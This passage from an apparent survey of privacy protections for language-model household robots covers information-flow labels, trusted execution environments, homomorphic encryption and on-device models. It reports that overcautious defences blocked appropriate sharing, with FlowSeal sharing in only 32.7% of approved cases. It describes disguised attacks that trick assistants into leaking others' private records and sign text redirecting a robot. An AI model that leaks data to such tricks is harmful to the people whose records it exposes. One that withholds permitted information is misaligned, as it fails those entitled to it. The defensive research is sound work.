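1. The robot labels its sources. The resident and a visiting nurse may read the transcript and a note about the tremor. The resident, the nurse, the cloud planner and the manufacturer may all read the map of the hall.
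2. A planner on the robot combines the transcript, the note and the map. Only the resident and the nurse may read all three, so only they may read the plan, including the instruction to hold the packet for 30 seconds.
3. The robot carries out the plan and records three attempts at the handover. The plan caused the movement, so the execution trace inherits the plan's label.
4. The manufacturer's diagnostic software requests the trace. The manufacturer is not a permitted reader, so the robot refuses.
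5. If the resident wants a repair, the resident can approve a limited release, such as the temperature of the gripper's motor. Security researchers call this declassification.

The same check could apply to actions. A dinner guest in the room is a recipient of anything the robot says or holds out, so the robot should wait. A neighbour at the window is harder to account for, because the robot may not know that anyone is watching.

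Labels also solve the coin-toss puzzle, in which a placeholder and a coin toss each reveal nothing alone but together reveal the resident's request. The placeholder would have passed a test that examined it alone, but it inherits the request's label because the software computed it from the request.

Lahjouji and Colaco rate information-flow control as the only mechanism in their survey that covers both compositional leaks and inferences drawn across sessions. They recommend it to developers who can adopt only one advanced control. However, its labels only pass on restrictions that somebody has already set. If the manufacturer may read both the kitchen's object list and the count of failed handovers, it may also read them together and could infer that the user has a tremor. No label restricts that inference because nobody told the robot about a tremor.

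Labels can also become too strict. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that nobody can yet tell which inputs a language model used, so its output has to carry the restrictions of all of them. Before long, nearly every record has the strictest label and the robot can share almost nothing. A VLA model would have this problem from the start, because each action can depend on the command and every image so far. The paper suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much each output reveals about each input, though that requires the same difficult measurement as a privacy budget.

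*AuthGuard-R* (2026) labels each value in a robot's planner with its source, such as the operator or the camera, so that text on a sign cannot change the robot's destination. A privacy system could use similar labels to track where the planner's data came from.

### A test of information-flow control

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, tested labels on personal assistants that handle private records. In their study, an outsider tries to get the assistant to reveal someone else's information. Earlier defences told the model to seek consent when it received a request for private data, so the new attacks disguise the request:

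- The attacker asks the assistant to fill in its part of a shared page.
- The attacker lists true and false facts and asks the assistant to delete the false ones, which confirms the rest.
- The attacker sends a harmless-looking message through one channel and collects the details through another.

A visitor could try the second trick on a household robot by asking it to throw away any medicine that doesn't belong to the resident.

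Shim and colleagues' defence, FlowSeal, runs outside the assistant's model. It labels protected records by owner, tracks which ones the assistant has read and intercepts every attempt to write or share. A summary inherits the restrictions of all its sources. If the recipient is not approved, a separate language model compares the proposed message with the protected records and allows or blocks it. This second model does not receive the attacker's conversation, so the attacker cannot easily manipulate it.

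| Attack | Private items leaked with consent instructions | Private items leaked with FlowSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Shared page | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false facts | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Separate channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across all eight attacks in the study, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of private items. With FlowSeal, the assistant completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative and 44.7% for the consent instructions in the table. Each run took 37% longer than with no defence and cost about 11 cents instead of 9. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack leaked nothing with FlowSeal, compared with 34.7% with another defence.

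Much of this success depends on the second language model. When Shim and colleagues replaced it with a rule that blocked every message to an unapproved recipient, leakage stayed low at 1.3%, but the assistant completed no ordinary tasks. A rule that allowed every message raised leakage to 24.9%. The labels guarantee only that a check takes place, so the proof of confidentiality has an exception for cases where the second model wrongly approves a message.

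FlowSeal also made the assistant too cautious when sharing was appropriate. In a test where the owner would have agreed if asked, the assistant shared the requested records in only 32.7% of cases with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% with the other defences. This was mostly because it asked for consent less often. A robot with the same problem could fail to tell a nurse what medication a resident takes, even when the nurse needs to know.

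Shim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might split one fact across several individually harmless messages that would each pass the check, which is another case of compositional leakage. Their attacker is also an outsider who asks questions, like the dinner guest. FlowSeal hides nothing from the company that runs the assistant's model, which receives the private records in the prompt.

### Protected hardware

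A trusted execution environment (TEE) lets a cloud server run a model without giving the server's operator access to the data. The hardware encrypts the memory with keys that the operator's software doesn't have. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running, which the robot can check before it sends a prompt.

This protection can now run on large servers with little loss of output. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that a well-configured TEE reduced output by about 1–3%, though ordinary software settings could raise the loss to 30–40%. They work for a confidential-computing company, but an academic study, *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), found broadly similar losses of 4–8% on Nvidia's older H100 chips.

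The gap between 1% and 40% comes largely from how software sends work to the chip. Each instruction passes through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, a model needed about 181 instructions for each step of its output, and the TEE increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When the software bundled the instructions together, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds. *EnclaveX* (2026) also found that the relative overhead is high for short inputs and small batches. A robot's short command therefore has a high relative overhead when processed alone, but a busy provider can reduce it by processing many customers' requests at once.

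Neither Asad and Grunseid nor *EnclaveX*'s speed tests show that the protection holds. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, broke it on recent Intel and AMD servers with less than $1,000 of equipment. The attacker needs physical access to the server's memory and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), must also compromise the core of the operating system. On Intel machines, the attack can extract the attestation key. An operator with that key could run a model outside a TEE and still pass the robot's attestation check.

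Intel and AMD say their TEEs aren't designed to stop such physical attacks, so customers still have to trust whoever controls the building. A TEE therefore protects better against an honest-but-curious provider, which wouldn't tamper with its own servers, than against a malicious one. It also protects against employees who can log in to a server but can't physically open it. It doesn't protect data that the software inside it writes to an ordinary log.

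SPINE's L4 calls for a TEE on the robot itself, which is less mature. In *AgenTEE*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) put an agent's software, its language model and outside apps into separate protected areas of a small computer, which slowed it by less than 5.15%. They used a prototype because no commercial hardware with the necessary Arm technology was available. Their design assumes that users trust the ordinary operating system that receives their commands, so malicious software there could still intercept the request for tablets. They exclude physical attacks, which matter more in a home, where relatives and burglars can reach the robot.

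### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption hides data from the provider without relying on special hardware. If a server has encrypted versions of 3 and 4, it can produce an encrypted 7 without learning any of the three numbers. Language models consist mostly of additions and multiplications, and software can approximate the remaining operations. Each multiplication uses up some of the encrypted data's capacity for further calculation, so the server must regularly restore that capacity in a slow step called bootstrapping.

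*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the latest speeds for processing encrypted prompts. Llama-3-8B, a small language model, took 21.6 to 41.2 seconds to process an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens (about 100 words) on eight graphics processors, and 85 to 157 seconds on one. These times don't include generating the answer. A household robot's prompt may include several hundred words about the resident, and often images.

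Encrypted computation is improving quickly. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a much smaller and older model, in 24.6 seconds on one processor, compared with 602 seconds in earlier work. *Cachemir* (2026) extends encrypted computation to text generation. For now, a robot could use it only for questions that don't need a quick answer. Fan et al. list homomorphic encryption among the techniques for L4, where the main example is detecting a fall, but they would use it only when the risk justifies the delay.

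Even with perfect encryption, the provider could still see the time and size of each request. The robot also has to decrypt the plan to carry it out, so an insider could read the plan if the robot then logged it.

### Keeping the model on the robot

A robot that runs all its models itself does not need to send prompts to a provider. This also removes the network traffic between robot and planner, which neither a TEE nor homomorphic encryption does. The robot may still upload logs for repairs or training, and people can still watch it work.

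The main drawbacks are weaker planning, as in *PlanTwin*'s tests of local models, and shorter battery life. *PAAC* (2026) describes the trade-off between privacy and reasoning ability in software agents. It has a cloud model reason about placeholders while the device fills in the real values. This keeps more of the cloud model's ability, but as with MemPrivacy, the provider can still learn from each placeholder's type and frequency.

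### Which control protects against whom

The table assumes that each control works as designed. Most entries are inferences from how the controls operate, because few of the controls have been tested against these adversaries on a robot. "Cloud data" means anything the robot sends to a cloud model, from any stage of the pipeline.

| Control | Honest-but-curious provider | Insider with log access | Outside observer | Stages covered | Main cost or weakness |
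|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Hides values, but not patterns of use | Hides values in cloud logs, unless the insider has the key table | No protection | Instruction, planning | Planner may need the hidden fact |
| Task-specific exports | Partial | Partial, if the full data stay unlogged | No protection | Perception, planning | Layout still reveals the type of room |
| Abstract plans with a budget | Partial | Partial for cloud logs | No protection | Planning | Lower plan quality |
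| SPINE's levels | Strong at L4, weaker below | Strong for data the robot has wiped | Little protection, and detours can give secrets away | All four | Refused tasks, no measurement of leakage |
| Information-flow control | Strong for data the provider may not read | Strong if every log obeys the labels | Covers people the robot can detect, but not eavesdroppers | All four in principle | Blocks legitimate sharing, misses secrets made from unrestricted data |
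| TEE in the cloud | Strong unless the provider tampers with the hardware | Strong until data reach an ordinary log | No protection | Cloud data | About 1–8% in speed if well configured |
| Homomorphic encryption | Strong, except for timing and size | Strong in the cloud, none for decrypted logs | No protection | Cloud data | Tens of seconds or more per short prompt |
| Models on the robot | Strong if the robot uploads nothing else | No protection for stored logs | Removes planner traffic, but behaviour stays visible | All four | Weaker planning, shorter battery life |
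| Short retention | No protection while data are in use | Strong for data the company has really deleted | No protection | All four | Less evidence after an accident |
| Padding and fixed schedules | No protection | No protection | Hides traffic patterns, but not visible behaviour | Network traffic from any stage | Delay and extra bandwidth |
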